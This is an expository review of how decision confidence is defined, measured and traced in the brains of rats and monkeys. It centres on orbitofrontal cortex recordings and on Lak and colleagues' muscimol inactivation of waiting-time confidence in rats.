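# Neural dissociations of confidence from decision in rats and monkeys

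## Confidence, choice and how each is measured in animals

Decision confidence is a subject's estimate of the probability that a choice it has made is correct. People who choose between two answers can usually say how sure they are, and psychologists have collected such ratings since the 1880s. Rats and monkeys cannot give ratings, but they can wait for a reward that only a correct choice brings, bet on the outcome, or turn the choice down for a smaller, certain reward. Neuroscientists treat these behaviours as measures of confidence and look for the brain areas they depend on.

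In several experiments, disrupting one brain area disturbed confidence behaviour but left choices as accurate as before. Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, temporarily silenced the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area involved in predicting the outcomes of actions, in rats that had learned to tell odours apart. The rats judged the odours as well as before, but their willingness to wait for a reward became a poorer guide to whether they had judged correctly. Such a disruption may destroy the confidence estimate itself, or it may leave an estimate intact elsewhere in the brain but cut it off from the behaviour that expresses it. Telling these apart requires an exact account of what confidence is and what each behavioural task measures.

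### A noisy reading and a boundary

Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs (2016), in *A Mathematical Framework for Statistical Decision Confidence*, define confidence as the probability that the chosen option is correct, given the evidence used to choose it. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of decisions based on noisy evidence, turns this definition into a quantity a nervous system could compute.

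In the odour task, a rat sniffs a mixture of two odours and goes to the left or right port depending on which odour dominates. Let *m* be the percentage of the first odour in the mixture. The rat has access only to an internal reading of *m*, called *m′*, which noise in the senses and the brain pushes up or down. A mixture with 56% of the first odour may produce a reading of 61 on one trial and 48 on the next. The rat goes right if the reading is above a boundary, *b*, at 50, and left if it is below. The reading of 48 therefore leads to an error, even though the rat applied its rule correctly.

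The side on which the reading falls gives the choice, and its distance from the boundary gives the confidence:

C = ½[1 + erf(|m′ − b| / (σ√2))]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and erf, the error function, converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability under the bell curve. A reading exactly on the boundary gives C = 0.5, one a quarter of a standard deviation away gives 0.60, and one a full standard deviation away gives 0.84. If σ were 10 percentage points, readings of 47.5 or 52.5 would give 0.60, and readings of 40 or 60 would give 0.84. C never falls below 0.5, because a subject that thought its choice was probably wrong would have chosen the other option.

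The reading varies from trial to trial even when the mixture stays the same, so confidence varies too, and it carries information about accuracy that the mixture alone does not. The model also predicts that as stimuli get easier, confidence should rise on correct choices and fall on errors. With σ still at 10 points and a mixture containing 56% of the first odour, the readings that lead to errors lie on average about 6 points on the wrong side of the boundary. With an easy mixture of 80%, a reading has to stray 30 points to cause an error, and the few that do land on average only about 3 points past the boundary. The waiting times of the ten rats that Lak and colleagues trained followed the predicted pattern, and Sanders (2013), in *A computational framework for understanding decision confidence*, found it in people's confidence ratings.

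### Two readouts from the same evidence

The formula uses only the information already used to make the choice, plus an estimate of the noise. *Confidence as Bayesian Probability* (Meyniel, Sigman and Mainen, 2015) expresses this with a single decision variable, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two options. Its sign determines the choice, and its absolute value determines the confidence. A confidence of 0.84 corresponds to odds of about 5.3 to 1 for the chosen option, and a confidence of 0.60 to odds of about 1.5 to 1.

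Meyniel and colleagues use "readout" for a process that extracts a summary from a richer neural representation. A readout of the choice reduces the evidence to left or right and discards how strong it was. Any behaviour that depends on confidence needs another readout, which keeps the strength of the evidence but not its direction. Both readouts can draw on the same population of neurons.

The signal-detection account is compatible with two possibilities that Lak and colleagues describe for how the brain computes choice and confidence. A separate, second-order circuit might convert the decision circuit's representations into a confidence signal, in which case damage to the second circuit could impair confidence but spare choice. Alternatively, the same neurons might compute both, since any statistically sound inference requires weighing the reliability of the evidence. In that case, no brain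 area would be specific to confidence.

### Accuracy, sensitivity and bias

An intervention can change behaviour in a confidence task in several ways, only some of which amount to a loss of confidence. First-order performance is accuracy on the task itself, here the share of mixtures that the rat classifies correctly. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, distinguish two other quantities that researchers often conflate. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates a subject's correct choices from its errors. Confidence bias is the subject's overall tendency to express high or low confidence, regardless of sensitivity.

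The usual measure of sensitivity is the type-2 AUROC, the probability that a randomly picked correct trial had higher confidence than a randomly picked error. Suppose a rat completes seven trials with the same mixture, gets four of them correct, and its waiting time is used as the measure of its confidence. It waits 8, 6, 5 and 3 seconds after the correct choices and 7, 4 and 2 seconds after the errors. Pairing each correct trial with each error gives twelve pairs, and the correct trial has the longer wait in eight of them. The type-2 AUROC is therefore 8/12, or 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

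The measure's name comes from an equivalent way of calculating it. Waits longer than a chosen cut-off, say 4.5 seconds, count as high confidence. At that cut-off, three of the four correct trials count as high confidence (the type-2 hit rate), as does one of the three errors (the type-2 false-alarm rate). Plotting one rate against the other at every cut-off gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, and the area under it is again 0.67.

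| Invented case | Waits after correct choices (s) | Waits after errors (s) | Accuracy | Mean wait (s) | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8, 6, 5, 3 | 7, 4, 2 | 4 of 7 | 5 | 0.67 |
| Every wait two seconds longer | 10, 8, 7, 5 | 9, 6, 4 | 4 of 7 | 7 | 0.67 |
| Same seven waits, reshuffled | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 7, 5, 3 | 4 of 7 | 5 | 0.50 |

Adding two seconds to every wait changes the bias but not the sensitivity. Reshuffling the waits across trials eliminates the sensitivity without changing the accuracy or the average wait. An experimenter who looked only at average waiting times would therefore detect the change in bias but miss the loss of sensitivity.

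The type-2 AUROC depends on first-order performance, which is a problem for every inactivation experiment. Fleming and Lau give the example of a subject who performs at chance. All of that subject's correct answers are lucky guesses, so nothing in the evidence could distinguish them from errors, and metacognitive sensitivity must be zero. When performance is above chance, a drug that makes odours harder to judge will still lower the type-2 AUROC, even if it doesn't affect the confidence process. A fall in sensitivity is therefore informative mainly when accuracy has held steady.

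When accuracy does change, researchers can use a related measure, meta-*d′*. It expresses sensitivity as the quality of evidence that an ideal judge of its own choices would need to produce the observed confidence. Dividing meta-*d′* by *d′*, the quality of evidence behind the choices, gives metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence available for the decision was lost in the confidence judgement.

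When easy and hard stimuli are mixed, a rat that had merely learned to wait longer after easy mixtures would score above 0.5, because it makes fewer errors on them. The comparison is clearest within one level of difficulty, where correct trials and errors differ only in internal noise.

These measures don't depend on what kind of system makes the choices. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), for instance, measures accuracy, bias and type-2 AUROC separately for language models' diagnoses.

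### Opting out, betting and waiting

Experimenters cannot collect confidence reports from animals directly. *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, a study of parietal neurons in monkeys, points out that they have to infer confidence from behaviour. The three main types of task differ in how much experimenters can infer from them.

In an opt-out task, the animal may decline the choice for a smaller, certain reward. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* describes a common version for monkeys, in which the animal watches a patch of moving dots and then looks at one of two targets to indicate the direction of motion. A correct choice earns a large drop of juice, and an error leads to a short timeout with no juice. On a random half of the trials, a third target appears during the delay before the response, and looking at it always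 earns a smaller drop. "Opt-out" describes this procedure better than "post-decision wagering", the name used in some of this literature, because a monkey that chooses the third target never reports a direction.

Monkeys choose the sure target more often when the motion is weak or brief. This alone proves little about confidence, because an animal could learn to treat "hard to see" as a third kind of stimulus with its own rewarded response. If so, its accuracy at any given motion strength would be the same whether or not the sure target was offered. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, two monkeys were more accurate when they passed up the sure target than when it was not offered, so they had evidently declined on the trials where their own reading of the motion was poor.

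A poor reading can have causes other than weak evidence. Sanders notes that an animal aware of its own inattention would produce the same result. Suppose a monkey attends on 80% of trials and gets 90% of those right, and guesses on the rest. Without a sure target, it scores 82%. If it takes the sure target whenever its attention has wandered, it scores 90% on the trials it accepts, and so passes the test without assessing any particular choice. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* rejects this explanation, citing the accuracy difference and earlier quantitative analyses of the monkeys' behaviour. The argument depends mostly on those analyses, because the accuracy difference fits both explanations.

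Low motivation raises a similar problem. In *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) describe it as response competition, in which an animal with little drive to pick either of the main options chooses the alternative response by default. A drug that reduced an animal's motivation, or made the small reward more attractive, could therefore increase opting out without changing the animal's estimate of being correct.

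These ambiguities are hard to resolve because the animal makes no choice on an opt-out trial. The experimenter cannot know whether it would have been right, and so cannot count how often low confidence went with an error, which is necessary for computing the type-2 AUROC. Lak and colleagues therefore argue that a confidence task should record the choice and the confidence in it on the same trial. Post-decision wagering in the strict sense does this, because the subject first chooses and then stakes time or reward on the choice. This order also removes response competition between the wager and the choice.

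The simplest wager is a binary bet. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes an experiment by Kornell, Son and Terrace in which rhesus monkeys saw six pictures and then had to find one of them among nine. After touching a picture, the monkey chose between two icons. The high-confidence icon brought a large reward if the answer was correct and nothing if it was wrong, while the low-confidence icon brought a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the high-confidence icon more often after correct answers than after errors.

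Bets of this kind depend heavily on the payoffs. Sanders discusses a well-known human case, the patient GY, whom brain damage had left blind in half of his visual field. GY still detected patterns there with 70% accuracy, but after correct answers he staked £1 on 67 occasions and 50p on 74, as if at random. Anyone who performs above chance at such a task does best by always staking the larger sum. At 70% accuracy, with the stake either won or lost, £1 returns 40p on average and 50p returns 20p. GY's bets might therefore reflect a poor betting policy or a dislike of losses, rather than accurate choice without confidence. A binary bet also gives only one point on the type-2 curve, because it has a single cut-off between high and low confidence.

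Waiting-time tasks replace the bet with a graded measure, how long the animal will wait for a reward. In the task that Lak and colleagues designed, the rat chose a port and kept its snout there until water arrived, between half a second and eight seconds later. No signal marked an error, so a rat that had chosen wrongly waited until it gave up and started a new trial. The experimenters drew the delays from an exponential distribution, which kept the chance of imminent reward roughly constant and gave the rat no fixed moment at which to leave. Because reward normally ends the wait on correct trials, they withheld it on 10–15% of them, called catch trials, to measure how long the rat would have waited. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance* adapts the method to monkeys, which keep a hand pressed on the chosen picture.

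Sanders points out that waiting time depends not only on confidence but also on what the animal has learned about the delays, how it values its time and how precisely it can judge elapsed time. In the model of Lak and colleagues, where the best waiting time grows with confidence, a change in the value of time lengthens or shortens all waits by the same amount, provided none reaches zero. This shifts bias but would not change the type-2 AUROC. A less precise sense of time is a bigger problem, because it would add noise to the waits and lower the measured sensitivity even if the underlying confidence estimate were intact. Inattention also remains a possible explanation, since a distracted rat might both make more errors and leave sooner. Still, with a choice and a wait from the same trial, an experimenter can at least test whether the waits follow the pattern that the noise model predicts.

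### Dissociations and higher-order states

A dissociation is a result in which an intervention changes one ability but not another. In a double dissociation, a second intervention does the reverse. Researchers often cite dissociations as evidence that two abilities depend on separate processes.

Whether a process is separate and whether it is higher-order are different questions. A higher-order state represents another of the system's own mental states. Subias and colleagues, following the psychologist Josef Perner, distinguish being in a state, such as uncertainty, from knowing that one is in it.

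## Confidence signals in the rat orbitofrontal cortex

In 2008, before Lak and colleagues silenced the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), Adam Kepecs, Naoshige Uchida, Hatim Zariwala and Zachary Mainen published an experiment in which single neurons in this area appeared to track how likely a rat's choice was to be right. Kepecs concluded that confidence estimation is "a core component of the process of decision-making" and probably exists throughout the animal kingdom (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2008). Some researchers had thought that it required metacognition or even conscious awareness.

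### Firing between the choice and the reward

The rats sorted odour mixtures into two categories, and the experimenters varied the difficulty by changing how close the mixtures were to the category boundary. The rats received a reward for every correct choice and never for an error. Mainen and Kepecs (2009) explain in *Neural representation of behavioral outcomes in the orbitofrontal cortex* that, because this reward rule involves no chance, the rat's uncertainty about the reward comes from its own imperfect perception. A rat that can assess the quality of its evidence on the current trial can therefore predict the reward better than it could from past experience alone.

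The researchers examined firing during outcome anticipation, the period between the rat's choice and any reward. The rat had not yet received any external feedback, so the neurons could not have been responding to the reward or its absence. About one third of the OFC neurons fired as the confidence models predicted. One class fired more as uncertainty rose, and another fired less.

Neurons in the first class, which fire more under uncertainty, could be signalling either low confidence or high risk. Mainen and Kepecs suggest that the OFC may represent the variance of the expected outcome as well as its average. The odour task cannot separate the two readings because the probability of reward, *p*, determines both quantities. The average outcome is *p* and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which falls from 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 to 0.13 when *p* is 0.84.

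In another version of the task, the experimenters delayed the reward and let the rat abandon the trial to start a new one. The rats abandoned more trials after wrong choices than after right ones (Rolls, Grabenhorst and Deco, 2010, *Decision making, errors, and confidence in the brain*). Among the wrong choices, they abandoned more when the mixture had been easy (also discussed in Rolls, *Choice difficulty and confidence in the brain*). The second result is more informative because a rat that merely disliked hard mixtures would have abandoned more trials when the mixture had been hard.

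### The pattern on correct choices and errors

The behaviour on easy errors is what the distance-to-boundary model predicts, since the few readings that stray across the boundary from an easy mixture mostly land just past it. Averaging the confidence formula separately over the readings that lead to correct choices and those that lead to errors gives the exact prediction. Here *d* is the mixture's distance from the boundary, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations:

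Mean confidence when correct = ½[1 + Φ(d / σ√2)² / Φ(d / σ)]

Mean confidence when wrong = ½[1 + Φ(−d / σ√2)² / Φ(−d / σ)]

With σ at 10 percentage points, as before, the model predicts these values:

| Share of first odour | Choices correct | Mean confidence when correct | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 56% | 73% | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 68% | 96% | 0.92 | 0.64 |
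| 80% | 99.9% | 0.98 | 0.61 |

On a graph of confidence against how easy the decision is, the lines for correct choices and errors start together at 0.75 and spread apart. Kepecs and his co-workers used this pattern, called the folded X, as the signature of a confidence signal. The pattern is upside down in neurons that fire more under uncertainty.

A neuron that encoded only the learned value of each stimulus could not produce this firing pattern. The 56% mixture leads to a reward on 73% of trials, so the neuron would fire at the rate matching that value whether the rat had just chosen correctly or not. Its firing would rise as the mixtures got easier, for both correct choices and errors. A neuron that tracked recent rewards could not produce the pattern either. In reinforcement learning, the standard theory of learning from reward, the expected outcome is a weighted sum of earlier outcomes,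 which contains no information about the noise on the present trial. Mainen and Kepecs report that predictions learned from past outcomes could not explain the firing.

The folded X rules out values learned for each mixture, but not values learned for each internal reading. A brain might store the average reward that has followed each reading. When only correct choices earn a reward, that average is the probability of being correct given the reading, which is how the model defines confidence. A neuron encoding this average would show the whole folded X. The pattern therefore does not show whether the brain calculates the probability from knowledge of its own noise or learns it from experience.

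Confidence and value are also hard to separate because a confident rat expects more reward. Mainen and Kepecs left open whether the neurons that track confidence also respond to other aspects of expected value. Kepecs's laboratory later trained rats on a task that combined perceptual decisions with decisions about value. Medical Xpress' *Key mystery about how the brain produces cognition is finally understood* (2019) reports that many OFC neurons matched a mathematical model of the rats' choices, which predicted how a confidence signal should vary with difficulty and with the option chosen. A clustering analysis that did not assume any such model sorted the neurons into distinct groups, each corresponding to a decision variable. Neurons that project to the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex, signalled value but not confidence. This suggests at least some of the area's neurons specialise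 in one or the other.

### How far the pattern can be trusted

*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, by Fleming and Daw (2017), compares models in which a single internal sample determines both choice and confidence with models in which confidence depends on its own sample. All of them produce the folded X, so finding it in a neuron or in behaviour cannot show whether the brain has a separate process for confidence.

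The pattern also does not identify the calculation behind confidence. *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* (2025) tests seven rules for deriving confidence from a neural network's outputs, including the gap between the two strongest outputs and the entropy, a measure of how evenly the outputs are spread. With every rule, confidence was higher on easy correct trials than on hard ones, and lower on easy errors than on hard ones. The human participants showed the same pattern. Their mean rating rose from 3.39 on hard correct trials to 3.66 on easy ones, but fell only slightly on errors, from 2.74 on hard trials to 2.68 on easy ones.

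The most important alternative for the rat neurons is that they carry the distance between the reading and the boundary without converting it into a probability. As long as the noise stays constant, the two quantities rise and fall together, so either would produce the folded X. When the noise changes, however, the same distance corresponds to a different chance of being right. In people, Xue and colleagues (2024) compared 16 models across three experiments and found overwhelming support for those in which confidence depends directly on the strength of the sensory evidence, over those that compute the probability of being correct. The result may not hold for rats, but it shows that a folded X is weak evidence for a probability calculation.

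Genuine statistical confidence can also lack the signature. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, show that the prediction assumes the subject has no separate information about the current trial's difficulty. They give the example of a driver trying to tell a red traffic light from a green one in heavy rain. The driver can see that the view is poor, and a sensible estimate of confidence should take this into account. In their simulations, when subjects had reliable information about difficulty, confidence rose as trials got easier, on errors as well as on correct choices. Using this information made confidence a better predictor of accuracy when the information was reliable, and never made it a worse one. A neuron that computed confidence in the best possible way could therefore lack the signature.

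Rausch and Zehetleitner also cite work by Adler and Ma, who found that the pattern depends on the range of stimuli and on how the stimuli relate to the correct answer. If a stimulus makes one answer more likely but not certain, confidence on errors need not fall as stimuli get easier. Even the starting value of 0.75 requires stimuli that vary continuously over a wide range, whereas experiments usually use a few fixed levels of difficulty.

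These objections weaken the signature's use as a universal test more than they weaken the odour experiment. Xue, Fung and Rahnev (2026), in *Stimulus reliability but not boundary distance manipulations violate the folded-X pattern*, asked 78 people to judge whether a striped patch, or a field of moving dots, was oriented to the left or right of a 45-degree line. When they made the task easier by moving the orientation further from 45 degrees, confidence rose on correct trials and fell on errors, as the folded X requires. When they made it easier by raising the contrast of the patch or the share of dots moving together, which made the stimulus clearer, confidence rose on both correct trials and errors.

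Changing the proportions of two odours is a manipulation of the first kind because it moves the stimulus relative to the boundary. The folded X is therefore a reasonable prediction for the rats, and their restarts fitted it. In the monkey tasks, experimenters vary motion strength, which is a manipulation of the second kind, so the same test is less suitable there. In the odour task, a folded X in a neuron's firing shows that the neuron is not tracking only the mixture's value, its difficulty or recent rewards. The pattern cannot distinguish a probability of being correct from a measure of the strength of the evidence.

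### The same neurons for smells and sounds

In *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Masset, Ott and colleagues (2020) say that to support metacognition, a neural signal must result from a statistical computation, predict behaviour that depends on confidence, and be abstract. By abstract, they mean that it arises whatever the source of the evidence and informs more than one behaviour. If a neuron tracks confidence only in judgements about odours, its signal might be specific to smell.

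Researchers trained rats to make choices using either smells or sounds and recorded from single OFC neurons. The same neurons encoded confidence for both senses. This makes it harder to interpret the signal as raw distance from a decision boundary, because percentages of odour and measures of sound have no common unit. A signal that covers both senses needs a shared scale. That scale could be the probability of being correct, but it could also be distance divided by the noise in each sense, which would rank choices in the same way. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the neurons encode confidence in a form common to both senses than that they encode an explicit probability.

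The neurons' activity also predicted time investment, or how long the rat would wait for a reward on the current trial. The restart experiment had shown that rats act on their confidence, but until this study it was unknown whether the neural signal predicted such behaviour. The activity also predicted changes in the rat's choice strategy from one trial to the next. According to reinforcement learning, confidence should affect later choices because an animal should adjust more when an outcome differs more from what it expected. A reward worth 1 exceeds expectations by 0.4 if the rat's confidence was 0.6, but by only 0.05 if its confidence was 0.95, so a reward should influence the next choice more when the rat was less confident.

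A neuron whose firing predicts waiting time might simply reflect preparation for the movement with which the rat leaves. It is less clear why such a neuron would also predict how the rat chooses on a later trial. A confidence estimate available to several processes would explain both results, and Masset and colleagues call the signal consistent with a metacognitive process. But a signal about the chance of reward could also predict both behaviours, so predicting both is not enough to show that the signal represents the rat's own decision.

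### Later recordings in rats

In a later project linked to the study of smells and sounds, a researcher recorded from inhibitory neurons that contain the protein parvalbumin and act locally within the cortex. Many of them became active just when a rat gave up waiting, according to the project report published by the German research funder DFG. Their activity predicted the decision to leave, which suggests that some OFC cells help convert confidence into action.

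Where the signal goes is less certain. Anderson, Lambourne and colleagues (2024) recorded from the OFC while rats made choices about sounds and then waited for a delayed reward, and they described the OFC's outputs to other brain areas as still unclear. In the same laboratory, Murphy (2025) followed up this work in *Optotagging-Based Identification of Confidence Networks in the Orbitofrontal Cortex of Rats*, studying "ramp and collapse" cells, whose firing climbs while the rat anticipates a reward and drops abruptly before a decision point. To trace the cells' connections, Murphy used light to trigger impulses that travelled backwards along their fibres from the target areas. Some of the cells projected to the superior colliculus, which helps to direct movements towards targets, and others to the thalamic reticular nucleus or the pontine nucleus.

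Murphy interprets these cells as encoding confidence. Their firing pattern fits this interpretation, but it would also fit a signal that tracks elapsed time and ends when the animal is about to move. The traced cells that Murphy illustrates come from one rat, so the map of connections is preliminary.

*Neural coding of choice and outcome are modulated by uncertainty* (2025) reports calcium imaging, which detects active neurons by their fluorescence, in rats that worked under different reward schedules. As uncertainty increased, a larger share of OFC neurons responded selectively to the rat's choice and its outcome, but the secondary motor cortex showed no such increase. The OFC is thus sensitive to uncertainty from the reward schedule as well as from the rat's perception, so a neuron's response to uncertainty is not enough to identify it as a confidence neuron. Jeffrey Erlich and Xiaoyue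 Zhu found that rats can also combine their confidence in a perception with economic information (Cashin-Garbutt, 2025, *Decoding confidence*). A rat's final action may therefore reflect both, so it is even more important to vary them separately.

### Carrying a signal and needing it

These experiments show that OFC neurons carry a confidence signal, but not that a rat needs those neurons to act on its confidence. The OFC might receive a copy of an estimate that another area computes and sends directly to the circuits that control waiting. The recordings would then look the same, but the rat could match its waiting to its confidence just as well without the OFC.

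Research on value illustrates this gap. Mainen and Kepecs describe an experiment in which Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded from the OFC of monkeys choosing between juices. Some neurons followed the monkeys' preferences across different types and amounts of juice, as a signal of abstract value should. Yet in a separate experiment, rats with OFC damage could still learn that a cue predicted something good, but they could no longer predict *which* reward was coming. The two experiments used different species and tasks, but comparing them shows why a value signal in an area does not establish that judgements of value depend on that area. For confidence, the corresponding test is to silence the OFC while a rat decides how long to wait, as Lak and colleagues did.

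## Silencing the rat orbitofrontal cortex

A drug that silences the OFC could change a rat's waiting time for many reasons, so Lak and colleagues also derived how long a rat should wait at each level of confidence. This helps to distinguish a loss of confidence information from a loss of patience.

### When a rat should stop waiting

The rat gets no signal when it makes an error in the waiting task, so if it has waited three seconds without a reward, it may have chosen wrongly or the delay may just be long. The longer it waits without a reward, the more likely it is that its choice was wrong.

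The delays followed an exponential distribution with a time constant, τ, of 1.5 seconds. If the choice was correct, the probability that the water has still not arrived after *t* seconds is e^(−t/τ). If the choice was wrong, that probability is 1. For a rat that began its wait with confidence C, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it chose correctly, given that no water has come:

q(t) = C e^(−t/τ) / (1 − C + C e^(−t/τ))

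On a correct trial, water that has not yet arrived comes at a rate of 1/τ per second. Staying in the port therefore offers an expected q(t)/τ drops per second, a figure that falls as the wait goes on. Leaving lets the rat start a new trial, which is worth κ, the average number of drops per second that it earns over the session. The rat does best to stay while q(t)/τ exceeds κ and to leave when the two are equal. Setting q(t) equal to κτ and solving for *t* gives the optimal waiting time:

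WT = τ ln[(C / (1 − C)) · (1 − κτ) / (κτ)]

Suppose the rat earns one drop every 7.5 seconds, so that κτ is 0.2. It should leave when the probability that it chose correctly has dropped to 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. A rat with a confidence of 0.9 starts at odds of 9 to 1, which have to shrink 36-fold. The odds fall by a factor of about 2.7 for every 1.5 seconds without water, so the rat should leave after about 5.4 seconds. A rat with a confidence of 0.6 starts at odds of 1.5 to 1 and should leave after about 2.7 seconds.

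The formula uses confidence as the chance of reward, which is slightly too high because a correct choice earns nothing on catch trials. At C = 1 the formula gives an infinite wait, but if the experimenters withhold 10% of the rewards, a rat that is certain of its choice has only a 0.9 chance of water and should give up after 5.4 seconds.

To compare real rats with this ideal, Lak and colleagues estimated each rat's noise from its choices alone. The estimates were about 18 percentage points of odour, compared with the 10 assumed in the earlier examples. The researchers then chose the value of κ that best reproduced each rat's overall distribution of waits, allowing for an imprecise sense of time. The fitted model closely predicted the difference between waits after correct choices and waits after errors, although neither step had used that difference. In all ten rats, choices followed by long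 waits were more accurate than those followed by short waits, even among mixtures of similar difficulty.

### The effect of muscimol

The researchers implanted two thin tubes (cannulae) in each hemisphere of nine rats. They used the tubes to inject muscimol, a drug that silences neurons by activating receptors for the inhibitory transmitter GABA. Testing began about half an hour later. Muscimol sessions alternated with control sessions, in which the rats received either salt water or nothing.

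Examination of the brains afterwards showed that only four rats had at least three of their four cannulae in the target, the lateral and ventrolateral OFC. The main analysis covers these four rats, which completed 24,032 control trials and 11,106 muscimol trials.

Muscimol did not detectably change how well the rats classified the odours, individually or as a group. The group's average waiting time also stayed the same, although it changed in one of the four rats. But waiting time was less closely related to whether the choice was correct, as the rats left sooner after correct choices than in control sessions and stayed longer after errors.

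The researchers measured sensitivity with a confidence-reporting index, which is the type-2 AUROC rescaled so that chance is 0 instead of 0.5. The index fell in all four rats. In control sessions, the rats classified odours much better on trials with long waits than on those with short waits, but this difference almost vanished under muscimol. The result is closer to the earlier invented example with reshuffled waiting times than to the one in which every wait grew by two seconds.

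### Patience, motivation and the sense of time

A loss of patience is a serious rival explanation, because the OFC affects waiting in general. *Serotonergic projections to the orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortices differentially modulate waiting*, a study of patience in mice, cites earlier work in which damaging or silencing the OFC impaired control of waiting and stimulating it improved performance.

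An impatient rat behaves as if its time were worth more. This raises κ and shortens every wait by the same amount, because κ and C are separate factors inside the formula's logarithm. The table compares this rat with one that has lost track of its confidence and treats every trial as if it had a 0.79 chance of being right.

| Invented case | Wait after a confident choice (C = 0.9) | Wait after a doubtful choice (C = 0.6) | Average |
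|---|---|---|---|
| Normal rat (κτ = 0.2) | 5.4 s | 2.7 s | 4.0 s |
| Impatient rat (κτ = 0.3) | 4.6 s | 1.9 s | 3.2 s |
| Rat with the same confidence on every trial | 4.0 s | 4.0 s | 4.0 s |

The muscimol result is in the direction given in the last row. Confident choices are more often correct, so when waits become uniform, they get shorter after correct choices and longer after errors. Impatience would have shortened both, as would a weaker desire for water if it made the rats more willing to give up. The rats also moved between the ports as quickly as before, which is evidence against a general slowing or a motor problem.

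The rats' normal behaviour also shows that waiting times can rise or fall overall without becoming a poorer guide to accuracy. In seven of the ten rats, the outcome of the previous trial influenced the next wait, which tended to be longer after a correct choice. Across the group, these shifts left the confidence-reporting index unchanged.

Stolyarova, Rakhshan and colleagues (2019), in *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence*, produced both patterns in a single task. Their rats judged whether a striped patch in visual noise was horizontal or vertical, then waited for a reward or started again. The researchers gave the rats engineered receptors so that a drug could silence chosen neurons. Silencing the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in learning about rewards, produced the pattern expected from a loss of patience. The rats waited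 4.6 seconds less on average, but still waited longer for clearer patches.

Silencing the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal area near the midline, made waits largely insensitive to clarity and lowered metacognitive efficiency by 0.24. Silencing the OFC had similar effects, but silencing the cingulate also lengthened the average wait by 3.5 seconds. Accuracy did not change significantly in either case. The cingulate result suggests that confidence-based waiting depends on at least one frontal area besides the OFC.

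A timing deficit is harder to rule out. Lak and colleagues infer from the unchanged average wait that the rats could still judge elapsed time, but imprecise timing could lower the confidence-reporting index without changing that average. Stronger evidence against a timing deficit is that the average waits after correct choices and after errors became more similar. Random timing errors would make the waits more variable but would not bring the two averages closer.

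Silencing the OFC could also weaken the link between confidence and waiting time by changing what the rats expected about the delays. *Complementary contributions of basolateral amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex to value learning* reports that rats with damage to the ventral OFC estimated the average delay before a reward normally, but not how much the delays varied. They concentrated their visits to the reward port in a narrow interval. A rat that expects water at about the same moment on every trial has good reason to stay until then and little reason to stay longer, whether it is fairly sure of its choice or very sure. Its waiting times would become more similar even if its confidence were intact, and their average need not change. Temporary silencing in a trained rat may not have the same effect as permanent damage, but the waiting data of Lak and colleagues do not rule out this explanation.

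### Injections outside the target

The five rats with misplaced cannulae served as an unplanned comparison group. In two, the cannulae reached the piriform cortex, the main cortical area for smell, as well as the OFC, and muscimol made both rats worse at classifying odours. In the other three, the cannulae lay outside the target area, and muscimol changed neither accuracy nor the pattern of waits. Lak and colleagues describe these three rats' cannulae as too far to the side in one passage and as extending back into the striatum in another, so it is unclear exactly which tissue the drug silenced.

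Confidence-based waiting was unaffected in the three rats, which suggests that surgery, injection and muscimol elsewhere in the brain are not enough to disturb it. Accuracy fell in the two rats with piriform injections, which shows that the odour task could detect a deficit. Otherwise, the main group's unchanged score could have meant only that the test was too crude to reveal one.

The two sets of injections do not establish a double dissociation, in which the OFC is needed for confidence and the piriform cortex for choice. That would require an intervention that impaired choices but spared confidence, and the piriform injections cannot show this because they also reached the OFC. Even injections confined to the piriform cortex might not show it, because a drug that makes odours harder to judge also lowers the type-2 AUROC. To show that confidence was spared, researchers would need a measure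 that accounts for the lost accuracy, such as metacognitive efficiency.

### Four rats and an unchanged accuracy

The large number of trials makes the estimates for each rat fairly precise, but it does not show how much the effect varies between rats. With four animals, a group comparison also has little power to detect a modest change in accuracy. The claim that silencing affected confidence but not choice depends on accuracy staying the same, which a nonsignificant difference does not establish.

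The noise model gives a rough estimate of how much an undetected change could matter. With noise of 18 points and a 60:40 mixture, an ideal rat would choose correctly on 71% of trials and have a type-2 AUROC of 0.68. If muscimol raised the noise to 20 points, accuracy would fall to 69%, which would be easy to miss in a small sample, and the type-2 AUROC would fall only to 0.66. An undetected loss this small could contribute to the result but could not by itself remove most of the accuracy difference between long and short waits.

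Silencing the OFC may have had some effect on the choice process, because the time the rats spent sampling the odour changed significantly in two of the four animals, though not across the group. Whether the OFC matters for accuracy may also depend on the task. In *Orbitofrontal cortex mediates the differential impact of signaled-reward probability on discrimination accuracy*, silencing the OFC in mice altered how a signal of reward probability affected their accuracy. Lak and colleagues offered the same drop of water for every correct choice, so their experiment could not have shown this effect.

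Because the reward was constant, the experiment also leaves unclear whether the orbitofrontal cortex has a specific role in confidence or predicts outcomes in general. *Distinct value computations support rapid sequential decisions*, a study of 291 trained rats, uses waiting to measure how much the animals value water rewards of different sizes. When the size is fixed, a rat's expected reward varies mainly with its confidence, so silencing the area would have the same effect in either case. An experiment that varied both the odour mixture and the amount of water could separate the two possibilities. If muscimol disturbed only the adjustment to confidence, the case for a specific role would be much stronger.

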